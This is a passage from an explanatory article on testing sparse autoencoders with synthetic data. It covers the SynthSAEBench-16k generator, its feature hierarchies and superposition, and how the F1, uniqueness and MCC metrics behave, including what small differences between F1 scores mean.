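# Testing sparse autoencoders on synthetic data: feature recovery and the significance of small F1 differences

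## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and why test it on artificial data?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. It takes a vector of numbers from inside the model, converts it into a much longer vector in which nearly all entries are zero, and rebuilds the original from the few nonzero entries. Researchers hope that each entry of the longer vector tracks a single concept, such as text in Korean or a citation in an academic paper. SAEs are a core tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

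Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE found them. So they also train SAEs on artificial data, which they generate from features they chose, and measure how many of those features the SAE recovers.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, computes a list of numbers called an activation vector for every token. Interpreting this vector one number, or neuron, at a time often fails. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic found a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

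The linear representation hypothesis locates concepts in directions instead of neurons. On this view an activation vector $x$ is a sum of feature directions:

$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length 1, $c_i$ is the strength with which the feature fires on this token, and $b$ is a constant offset vector. For most features on most tokens, $c_i$ is zero. This equation is an assumption about language models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) concede in *SynthSAEBench* that it may fail for some concepts. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact, though they read some of their results as a sign that features exist beyond any one model.

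The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for 512 mutually perpendicular directions and no more, so a network that represents more features than that has to let some directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It makes features hard to read off. Suppose one already knew the direction $d_i$ and tried to measure feature $i$ by projecting the activation onto it:

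$$d_i \cdot (x - b) = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The first term on the right is the quantity we want. The sum after it is interference from every other feature that fires on the same token and is not perpendicular to $d_i$.

For example, suppose three features in a plane point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. If the first and third fire together, each with strength 1, their sum is exactly the vector that the second would produce by firing alone with strength 1. Choosing between these two explanations requires an extra assumption, usually sparsity, which means that few features fire at once. Under that assumption, the explanation with fewer features is preferred. Here that is the second feature alone, which is wrong whenever the first and third actually fired.

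Finding the sparsest explanation exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Bricken and colleagues instead used an SAE, which computes an approximate answer quickly, partly because they were training on 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that stronger, iterative methods might recover features that the language model cannot access.

### The equations

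An SAE has two halves. In the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, the encoder computes a vector $f$ from the activation $x$, and the decoder computes a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from $f$:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f$ is a latent, and a latent fires on a sample when its value is above zero. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. Each latent has a column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder direction, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by the latents' values. The goal is for the decoder directions to match the $d_i$ in the sum of features above, and for the latents to match the $c_i$.

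Training minimises a loss with up to three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}(f) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first is the squared reconstruction error. The second, $\mathcal{S}$, grows as $f$ becomes less sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to reconstruction accuracy. Some designs add an auxiliary loss to reactivate unused latents. Training uses no labels identifying the features.

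Three quantities describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a sample. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is the score for always outputting the average activation. The third quantity is the number of dead latents, which never or almost never fire and so waste capacity. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. They counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens. With a shorter window, the same SAE would show at least as many dead latents.

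### The architectures

Most of the designs in current comparisons differ in how they select the latents that fire.

The standard L1 SAE uses a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and takes $\mathcal{S}$ to be the sum of the latents' values. That sum is easy to optimise, but it grows with how strongly latents fire as well as how many fire. Training therefore pushes all latents towards values that are too small, which makes the reconstruction less accurate.

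A TopK SAE drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents on each sample and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance. The drawback is that every sample gets the same number of latents, however much there is to represent. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this rule by keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ samples. Their SAE activated a single latent on some samples and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so the result for one sample no longer depends on the others in its batch.

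JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, which avoids the shrinkage caused by L1. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalised the number of active latents directly. Because that number changes in jumps, it has no slope for training to follow, so they used an approximate slope near the threshold. Reaching a chosen L0 requires tuning $\lambda$, whereas TopK allows L0 to be set directly.

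The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the loss and can use BatchTopK's selection rule. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained several nested SAEs at once, using, for example, the first 128 latents, then the first 512, and so on up to the full width. Each SAE must reconstruct the input using only its own latents, which favours general concepts in the early latents and leaves specific ones for the later latents.

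Matching Pursuit SAEs have no separate encoder and choose latents one at a time. At each step, they pick the latent whose decoder direction has the largest projection onto the unexplained part of the activation, subtract that latent's contribution, and repeat on the remainder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) presents the method as a tool for studying hierarchical features and explicitly does not claim that it is a superior architecture. The paper also notes that the procedure is greedy, so the best choice at each step may not produce the best set of latents.

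### Judging an SAE without an answer key

L0 and explained variance are easy to compute for any SAE, and most work on new designs has tried to improve one while holding the other fixed. But an SAE can score very well on both when its latents mean nothing. Gao and colleagues pointed out that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct each sample perfectly with a single active latent and contain no structure.

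Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled what has become the standard suite of tests for SAEs trained on language models. Lacking the true features, they measured things that a good SAE ought to make possible. Four of their measures matter most here:

- Sparse probing: train a simple classifier for a labelled concept, such as sentiment, on only the few latents most relevant to it, and record its accuracy.
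- Targeted probe perturbation: switch off the latents most relevant to one class of text and check that the classifier for that class gets worse while the classifiers for other classes do not.
- Spurious correlation removal: train a classifier on biased data, for instance with only male professors and only female nurses, then switch off the latents tied to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.
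- Automated interpretation: have a language model describe what makes a latent fire, then have it predict from the description which new texts will do so.

These measures do pick up differences that don't show up in reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. But the evidence is indirect. The first three tests depend on concepts that the researchers picked, and a low score may mean that the SAE missed a feature or that the language model never represented the concept as a single feature. Automated interpretation relies on another model's judgement instead of chosen concepts. The scores are also noisy, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concluded that targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal are too unreliable to evaluate SAEs.

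### Toy data with known features

Dictionary learning, the older field from which SAEs descend, works on the same problem for signals of any kind. It looks for a set of building blocks such that each signal is a sum of a few of them. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, is one of its classical algorithms. Researchers in this field commonly study artificial signals from a Bernoulli-Gaussian model, in which a biased coin flip determines whether each building block is present and a draw from a bell curve determines how strongly. Because the experimenters made the building blocks, they can check whether an algorithm found them by comparing its vectors with the true ones.

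Elhage and colleagues introduced artificial features to the study of superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They showed that superposition can arise during training when the features useful to a network are sparse in its data. They built their toy models to explain networks, but researchers soon used toy models to evaluate interpretability methods too. A year later, Bricken and colleagues relied on some to judge how much the offset terms mattered to their SAE.

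After that, many papers on SAEs built their own toy models. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used one model with 4 features and another with 12 to show how an SAE can drop a general feature on inputs where a more specific one fires. The 12 feature directions were mutually perpendicular, so that model had no superposition. Models like these are enough to show that a failure exists, but they are a poor basis for ranking methods, because the failure may matter more or less once thousands of overlapping features compete for the same latents.

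Larger toy datasets have a different weakness. Each is built with different choices, and those choices affect which method performs best. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) placed 100 random directions in 50 dimensions and made exactly 5 fire on every sample. By default its SAEs had 100 latents and used TopK with $k = 5$, matching both the number of features and the number active per sample. Nobody could arrange this match for a language model, where both numbers are unknown. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, a far more crowded space. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance between 0.67 and 0.73 there but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. This is strong evidence that an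 SAE can explain most of the variance in the data while recovering few of its features. It is much less clear whether TopK's advantage holds more generally, since no other group had tested its own methods on the same data.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued that existing synthetic models were too small, too unrealistic and too unstandardised for comparing architectures. They built a shared benchmark, SynthSAEBench-16k, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They defend artificial data as a minimum test. SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, so a design that fails on data constructed to satisfy that hypothesis is unlikely to work on a real model. However, a design that passes may still fail on a language model.

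The benchmark's main score is F1, which measures how closely the latents' firings match those of the true features. It runs from 0 to 1, and the best SAE in the original tests reached about 0.88. *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a later LessWrong post by one of the benchmark's makers, describes how an AI agent raised the score to 0.97 within about two days. A commenter then reported 0.989 with a method that switches off doubtful latents after the encoder has run. Is a method that scores 0.98 better than one that scores 0.97?

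## How is a benchmark with known features built?

The scores of 0.97 and 0.989 both come from SynthSAEBench-16k, so their meaning depends on its data. The data come from a synthetic model, a program that generates artificial activation vectors and records which features each one contains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote it as an extension of SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs. The program uses the equation from the previous section to compute each activation as a weighted sum of feature directions plus an offset. The experimenter sets the rules that determine every term.

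In the older Bernoulli-Gaussian model, each feature fires independently of the others. Concepts in real text aren't independent. For example, anything that is a golden retriever is also a dog. Small studies had already found that SAEs go wrong when features fire together or depend on one another, and the new program deliberately includes both conditions.

### Directions

The program first chooses a random direction for each of the $N$ features in a space of $D$ dimensions. For each one, it draws $D$ numbers from a normal distribution and divides the resulting vector by its length, which makes every direction equally likely. In many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions.

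Some pairs of feature directions are closer together than others by chance. An optional step moves the directions apart by using gradient descent to reduce the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs. This can't remove the overlap entirely, because the benchmark has 21 times as many features as dimensions.

### Which features fire

Next the program decides which features fire on a given sample. Each feature $i$ has a target firing probability $p_i$. The method is a Gaussian copula, a standard way to produce yes-or-no events that have chosen frequencies and are also correlated. The program draws one normally distributed number $g_i$ for every feature, and feature $i$ fires if $g_i$ is above a threshold:

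$$\tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a feature with a firing probability of 0.05, the threshold is 1.645, because a standard normal number exceeds 1.645 on 5% of draws.

The thresholds control how often each feature fires, and the correlations between the $g_i$ control how often features fire together. For example, if two independent features each fire on 5% of samples, both fire on 0.25% of them. A correlation of 0.05 between their $g$ values raises that to about 0.31%.

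A full table of correlations for 16,384 features would have 268 million entries. The program avoids storing it by building the correlations from a much smaller matrix $F$, with one row per feature and $r$ columns:

$$\Sigma = FF^\top + \mathrm{diag}(\delta), \qquad g = F\epsilon + \sqrt{\delta} \odot \eta$$

The vector $\epsilon$ holds $r$ random numbers that all features share on that sample, and $\eta$ holds one private random number for each feature. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The shared numbers act like hidden topics. Features with similar rows in $F$ depend on the same topics, so they tend to fire together. The program sets $\delta_i$ so that every $g_i$ has variance 1, which keeps the thresholds correct.

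The benchmark uses 25 shared numbers and draws the entries of $F$ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between two features' $g$ values then has a typical size of $\sqrt{25} \times 0.1^2 = 0.05$. These correlations are weak, and most of the dependence between features comes from the hierarchy described below.

### How strongly they fire

A feature that fires gets a strength from a rectified Gaussian, meaning a normal draw with negative values replaced by zero:

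$$c_i = z_i \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it does not, and $\epsilon_i$ is a new draw from a standard normal distribution. In the benchmark, the mean strength $\mu_i$ falls steadily from 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest. The spread $\sigma_i$ differs between features and is usually below 1.

Most features fire at about the same strength every time, and very weak firings are uncommon. This makes the benchmark easier. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the spread of firing strengths, the F1 score of every SAE they tested fell, which they attribute to weak firings that an SAE can't distinguish from interference.

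### Parents and children

The program then arranges some of the features in trees, where a child feature can fire only when its parent does. It works from the root of each tree downwards, so silencing a parent silences all of its descendants. It can also make siblings mutually exclusive, just as a dog may be a poodle or a golden retriever but not both. If several of these siblings are due to fire on one sample, the program keeps one at random and silences the rest.

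Both rules make child features fire less often than their targets. Take the parent above, with a firing probability of 0.05, and a child with a target of 0.01. If the program sampled the child at 0.01, the child would survive only on the 5% of samples where the parent also fires, which leaves a rate of 0.0005. To compensate, the program divides the child's target by the parent's:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.05} = 0.2$$

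It samples the child at 0.2, which lowers the child's threshold from 2.326 to 0.842. The child passes its threshold on 20% of samples and the parent on 5%. If the two draws are independent, both pass on 1%, as intended. Deeper in a tree, a child needs this correction only for its immediate parent, because the parent's own rate already includes a correction.

Mutual exclusion needs a second correction. The program multiplies the sampling rate by

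$$1 + \sum_{j} \frac{p_j}{p_{\text{parent}}}$$

where the sum runs over the child's siblings. Suppose the child has three siblings with the same target of 0.01. The factor is $1 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.6$, so the program samples each of the four at 0.32. With independent draws, each then fires on 0.98% of samples. Without this second factor the figure would be 0.74%.

The corrections are approximate, and sometimes no correction can reach the target rates. Mutually exclusive siblings can't fire more often in total than their parent, so four siblings with targets of 0.02 each, or 0.08 in total, can't all reach them under a parent that fires at a rate of 0.05. The library's documentation, Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, warns that full compensation may be impossible, especially when siblings exclude each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso nevertheless found that compensating brought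 the rates much closer to their targets.

Next, the program scales each surviving child by its parent's strength. It divides the parent's strength on that sample by the parent's mean strength and multiplies the child's strength by the result. If a parent that averages 5 fires at 6, its child becomes 20% stronger. This is meant to reflect that a passage strongly about dogs should also activate the feature for a particular breed more strongly.

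Finally, the program multiplies each direction by its strength, then adds up the results and the offset $b$, which is the same for every sample. During training, the SAE receives only this vector. The program keeps the list of strengths for the evaluation, where it serves as the answer key.

### The standard configuration

All of these settings are adjustable. SynthSAEBench-16k fixes them:

| Property | Setting |
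| --- | --- |
| Ground-truth features | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 768 |
| Target firing probabilities | Zipfian, from 0.4 down to 0.0005 |
| Trees | 128, with 4 children per parent and 3 levels below the root |
| Siblings | Always mutually exclusive |
| Features firing per sample (L0) | 34 on average |
| Recommended SAE width | 4,096 latents |
| Training data | 200 million samples |
| Training time | 15 to 20 minutes on one Nvidia H100 GPU |

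"Zipfian" means that firing rates follow a power law, as word frequencies do, so a few features are common and most are rare. Here the rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a feature's rank. Each tree contains $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85$ features, so the 128 trees contain 10,880. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree.

The L0 of 34 results from the firing probabilities and the tree rules; it was not set directly. It suggests that the compensation falls well short in this configuration. If the program rescales the power law linearly to fit its two end points, the target probabilities add up to about 59 firings per sample, so the trees would be removing about 25 firings that the compensation fails to restore. This doesn't affect the scoring, which uses the firings that actually occurred, but the target probabilities are a poor guide to how often features fire.

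Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched some of the numbers to Pythia-160m, a small open language model that is popular in research. The synthetic activations have 768 dimensions, like Pythia's, and about the same average length as those in its tenth layer. The number of features is limited to keep the program fast. With 16,384 features, it produces about 300,000 samples a second, so 200 million take around 11 minutes. With a million features, it produces only 7,000 a second, and 200 million would take about eight hours.

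The authors released the finished model for download and published the code with its random seed. Everyone therefore trains on the same directions, trees and correlations, and only the samples differ. This makes scores comparable between groups, but it also means a method can become tuned to the quirks of one particular set of random choices.

### Why the SAE has too few latents

The recommended SAE has one latent for every four features, so even if each latent tracks a different feature perfectly, 12,288 features have no latent. The 4,096 most frequent features account for about 25 of the 34 firings on an average sample, according to the benchmark documentation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The remaining nine or so firings still contribute to the activation, but an SAE whose latents all track the common features can't represent them separately.

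The authors chose this mismatch deliberately because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE trained on it has latents. They consider a test with exactly 16,384 latents unrealistic and unfair.

An SAE with 4,096 latents can't recover 16,384 features whatever its design, so a poor result may reflect the missing latents more than any weakness in the architecture. When an SAE has too few latents for correlated features, it also tends to mix parts of several features into one latent, which researchers call feature hedging. But if the authors are right that SAEs on language models also have too few latents, an architecture that handles the shortage badly should score lower.

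That is a convincing reason to include the mismatch, but how much of a given shortfall an architecture could avoid depends on what one measures. The F1 score averages over latents, so a feature without a latent doesn't lower the score. In the discussion under *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the post's author wrote that he was surprised a narrow SAE could detect firings so accurately, because he had expected hedging to prevent it. The F1 of 0.97 in that post came from SAEs with 4,096 latents.

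The objection is much stronger for decoder directions. The same author trained only a decoder, with 4,096 latents, and fed it the true firings, as a perfect encoder would. The decoder's directions had an average similarity of only about 0.87 with the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a parent has a latent but its four children do not, and each child fires on 20% of the samples where the parent fires, at about the same strength. The decoder can reduce its reconstruction error by adding a fifth of each child's direction to the parent's. If the five directions are perpendicular, the similarity between the decoder's direction and the parent's true direction becomes

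$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4 \times 0.2^2}} \approx 0.93$$

The decoder has met its training objective but moved away from the right answer. The mismatch therefore limits how high this kind of score can go, at least for SAEs that train on reconstruction error, so not all of the gap between the score and 1 is due to the architecture.

### How much the features overlap

The other main source of difficulty is superposition. To measure it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find each feature's closest neighbour and average the similarities:

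$$\rho_{\text{mm}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \neq i} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

The mean maximum cosine similarity is the average, over all features, of each feature's highest cosine similarity to any other feature. It is 0 when all directions are perpendicular and about 0.15 for SynthSAEBench-16k. That is four times the typical similarity between two random features, because each feature's maximum is taken over 16,383 other features.

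The authors measured the overlap for many combinations of $N$ and $D$. It fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D}$ and rose slowly with $N$. Random directions should behave this way, because the cosines between them are close to normal draws with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$. For $N = 16{,}384$ and $D = 768$, the usual approximation for the largest of $N$ such draws gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{D}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 9.70}{768}} \approx 0.16$$

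This is close to the reported value, and a standard second-order correction lowers it to 0.15. Without the factor of 2, the expression comes to only 0.11, and anyone using it to design a synthetic model would underestimate the overlap by roughly a quarter.

Adding features hardly changes the overlap, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. Adding dimensions reduces it. By this formula, increasing the number of features from 16,384 to a million in the same 768 dimensions would raise the overlap only from 0.16 to 0.19. The authors use this slow growth to defend the benchmark's size. A real language model probably has far more than 16,384 features, but they need not overlap much more than the benchmark's features do.

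An overlap of 0.15 can still matter because every feature that fires causes interference, and 34 fire on an average sample. If each has a strength of about 4.5, it adds or subtracts roughly $4.5 \times 0.036$ along the direction of another feature. These contributions partly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of $\sqrt{34} \times 4.5 \times 0.036$, or just under 1.

The rarest features fire at a strength of about 4, so a real firing is usually much stronger than the interference. But if such a feature fires on one sample in 2,000, interference could be mistaken for a firing on the other 1,999. A simple detector that measures the activation along the feature's direction and reports a firing whenever the result is above 2 would raise about 35 false alarms for every real firing. Raising the cutoff to 3 would reduce that to one or two, but the detector would miss about one real firing in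 six.

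## What does the F1 score measure, and what does it miss?

The simple detector at the end of the previous section raised false alarms, and with a higher cutoff it also missed real firings. An SAE's latents make the same two kinds of error, and the F1 score combines them into one number.

Take one latent and the feature it should detect. A true positive (TP) is a sample on which both fire. On a false positive (FP) only the latent fires, and on a false negative (FN) only the feature does. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches:

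$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. For example, a latent that fires on every sample has a recall of 1. If its feature fires on 1% of samples, the latent's precision is 0.01 and its F1 is 0.02, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.505.

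The F1 formula leaves out samples on which neither the feature nor the detector fires. Most features are rare, so these samples are the great majority, and a score that counted them would make nearly every detector look good. The detector with a cutoff of 2 raised about 35 false alarms for each real firing but was right on about 98% of samples, and its F1 is about 0.05. Raising the cutoff to 3 improves accuracy only to 99.9%, while F1 rises to roughly 0.5.

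### From a score to a number of errors

When precision and recall are equal, a latent misses as many firings as it invents. For every 1,000 times its feature fires, it then makes $2000 \times (1 - F_1)$ errors:

| F1 | Missed firings | False firings | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.88 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.974 | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| 0.989 | 11 | 11 | 22 |

A gain of 0.015 in F1 always removes 30 errors per 1,000 firings, but the share of errors it removes depends on the starting score. It removes one error in eight when the starting score is 0.88, and more than half when it is 0.974, the score of a supervised probe on this benchmark. Going from 0.97 to 0.98 cuts the errors from 60 to 40 per 1,000 firings. So a gap of a hundredth near the top of the scale can be a large improvement, if it is real.

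Converting F1 to an error count gives similar totals even when precision and recall differ. At an F1 of 0.88, a latent with perfect precision misses 214 of every 1,000 firings of its feature, while one with perfect recall adds 273 false firings for every 1,000 real ones. At 0.989, the total is about 22 in both cases.

### How the benchmark computes its score

An SAE's latents come without names, so the benchmark first has to decide which feature each latent should detect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the decoder for this. They compare the latent's decoder direction $w_j$, scaled to length 1, with every ground-truth direction and choose the closest:

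$$i^*(j) = \arg\max_i |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

The benchmark then runs the SAE on fresh samples and counts a latent as firing whenever its value is above zero, however small. It computes precision, recall and F1 for each latent against its matched feature and averages each measure over all the latents.

Because F1 is calculated for each latent before averaging, the average precision and recall don't always determine the average F1. Suppose one latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse. Each has an F1 of 0.18, so the average is also 0.18. But the average precision and average recall are both 0.55, which makes two very poor detectors look mediocre.

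The error counts above are also averages, with every latent weighted equally. An F1 score of 0.95 corresponds to an average of 100 errors per 1,000 firings of each latent's own feature. That average could come from 4,096 slightly inaccurate latents, or from about 3,900 perfect latents and 205 useless ones. These two SAEs would need very different repairs, and distinguishing them requires the distribution of per-latent scores.

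### What the average hides

Each latent is matched to a feature, and two latents can be matched to the same one. Suppose an SAE has two latents, and both point towards the dog feature and fire exactly when it does. Both score 1, so the average is 1, even though no latent tracks the cat feature. An SAE with 4,096 copies of one perfect latent would also have an F1 score of 1.

F1 penalises latents that split a feature between them. If one latent fires on half of the dog samples and another on the other half, each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. F1 also penalises absorption, where the latent for a general feature fails to fire when a more specific feature is present. If an otherwise perfect dog latent doesn't fire on poodles, which make up a fifth of the dog samples, its recall falls to 0.8 and its F1 to 0.89.

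Rare and common features have equal weight in the F1 score, even though their firing rates differ greatly. The benchmark's 128 most frequent features are the roots of its trees. If the power law for firing rates is scaled as the previous section estimated, these roots produce about 8 of the 25 firings per sample that come from the 4,096 most frequent features. With one latent per feature, the roots account for about a third of these firings but only 3% of the score. An SAE that got all 128 completely wrong and everything else right would score 0.97. Equal weighting makes sense because a rare feature may be the one a researcher is looking for, but it makes F1 a poor guide to how much of a typical activation an SAE explains correctly.

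The benchmark counts any value above zero as a firing, so a faint false firing counts as a full error. Suppose a latent fires with a strength of 4.5 all 1,000 times its feature is present, and with a strength of 0.05 another 1,000 times when the feature is absent. The false firings make up about 1% of its total activity, and with a threshold of 1 it would be a perfect detector. But the benchmark gives it a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

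This rule affects some architectures more than others. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs have thresholds that remove weak values, while a standard L1 SAE lets every positive value through. A low score for an L1 SAE could therefore rise somewhat if someone applied a cutoff to its latents after training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied cutoffs to their supervised probes, trying 499 for each feature on separate data and keeping the one with the highest F1.

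F1 also doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires. If every latent fired at half the correct strength, the SAE's F1 score would not change. The benchmark software reports this problem separately as shrinkage, which Decode Research defines as the ratio of the length of the SAE's output to the length of its input.

Dead latents are a less obvious source of small differences. A latent that never fires has no true positives, so the count formula gives it an F1 of 0 if its feature fires at all. But its precision is zero divided by zero, so the software needs a rule for that case. Decode Research's documentation gives the formulas but not the rule. The benchmark's average covers all latents, which suggests that it includes dead ones as zeros.

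If the software gives dead latents an F1 of 0 and includes them in the average, 41 dead latents among 4,096 lower the score by about 0.01, which is the gap between 0.97 and 0.98. If it leaves them out of the average, they don't affect the score. Two groups that use different rules, or different versions of the software, could therefore report different scores for the same SAE. The rule matters less for latents that are nearly dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many latents they had counted as dead in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did fire occasionally. Such a latent has a defined precision, but its recall is close to 0, and so is its F1.

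### Uniqueness and MCC

The benchmark reports two other measures of recovery. One is uniqueness, which detects the duplicate latents that F1 misses. It is the number of different features the latents match, divided by the number of latents. Two latents that both match the dog feature have a uniqueness of 0.5, and 4,096 copies of one latent have a uniqueness of 0.0002.

But uniqueness doesn't depend on how good the matches are. If an SAE had 4,096 random directions, each would still have some closest feature among the 16,384, and most of these features would be different. The expected number of distinct matches is

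$$16{,}384 \times \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{16{,}384}\right)^{4096}\right) \approx 3{,}624$$

This gives an SAE that has learned nothing a uniqueness of 0.88, higher than the 0.83 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report for trained Matching Pursuit SAEs at an L0 of 25. High uniqueness is therefore not evidence of good features, though a low value is still a warning.

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, measures how closely the decoder directions match the true ones. (The Matthews correlation coefficient, a different score for classifiers, has the same initials.) MCC requires a one-to-one matching. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, using each latent and each feature at most once. MCC is the average similarity of the pairs:

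$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ the number of features. For example, suppose two latents have these similarities to two features:

| | Dog | Cat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Latent B | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Both latents are closest to dog, so F1 would compare both with dog. The Hungarian algorithm can use dog only once. It pairs A with dog and B with cat, because this gives a total of 1.15 and the reverse pairing gives 0.95. The MCC is 0.575. With 4,096 copies of a single perfect direction, the MCC would be about 0.06.

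MCC also misses some failures, because it measures only the decoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin included a deliberately broken SAE with a shuffled decoder. Each latent still fires on the same samples but adds another latent's direction. Shuffling leaves the set of directions unchanged, so it can't change MCC or uniqueness. F1 should fall almost to zero, because the benchmark now compares each latent with a feature that has little to do with when the latent fires.

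As a best-case control, Chanin built an oracle whose decoder consists of the first 4,096 true directions and whose encoder returns the true strengths of those features. The oracle scores 1 on both MCC and F1.

### How F1 can be near 1 while MCC is not

No trained SAE has come close to the oracle's MCC. The AI agent's SAE from the opening section, with an F1 of 0.97, had an MCC of only 0.84. A latent can fire at almost exactly the right times and still have a decoder direction far from the feature's true direction.

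An SAE can have a high F1 even when its decoder directions are inaccurate, because the encoder alone determines when a latent fires. In the previous section's example of a parent whose four children have no latents, the parent latent's decoder direction tilted until its similarity to the parent's true direction was 0.93. Its similarity to each child's direction is only about 0.19, so the benchmark still matches the latent to the parent. If the latent fires exactly when the parent does, its F1 is 1. The decoder direction would have to tilt much further to change the match and therefore the F1.

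In the previous section, the decoder trained on the true firings reached an average similarity of only about 0.87, an angle of roughly 30 degrees. The oracle reaches 1 with the same number of latents, so this shortfall comes from minimising reconstruction error with a narrow decoder, not from the number of directions alone.

Uncovered children probably explain only part of the shortfall. The 4,096 most frequent features fill the top three levels of the trees and 1,408 of the 8,192 places in the lowest level. This leaves 1,696 features that have a latent but whose four children don't. Siblings exclude each other and have similar firing rates, so each child can fire on at most about a quarter of the samples where its parent fires. By the previous section's formula, the parent's similarity then falls no lower than

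$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4 \times 0.25^2}} \approx 0.89$$

If the other 2,400 latents were perfect, the average would be about 0.96, so something else must account for most of the drop from 1 to 0.87. One possible cause is the parents and children that both have latents. If a parent rarely fires without one of its children, there are few training samples that help separate their directions.

Comparing an MCC with 0.87 is therefore more informative than comparing it with 1. The agent's SAE is 0.03 short of 0.87 and 0.16 short of 1. But 0.87 comes from an informal experiment and is not a proven bound, and a different loss might do better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard learning clean directions with too few latents as the problem that new designs should solve.

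### Why the two scores prefer different L0 settings

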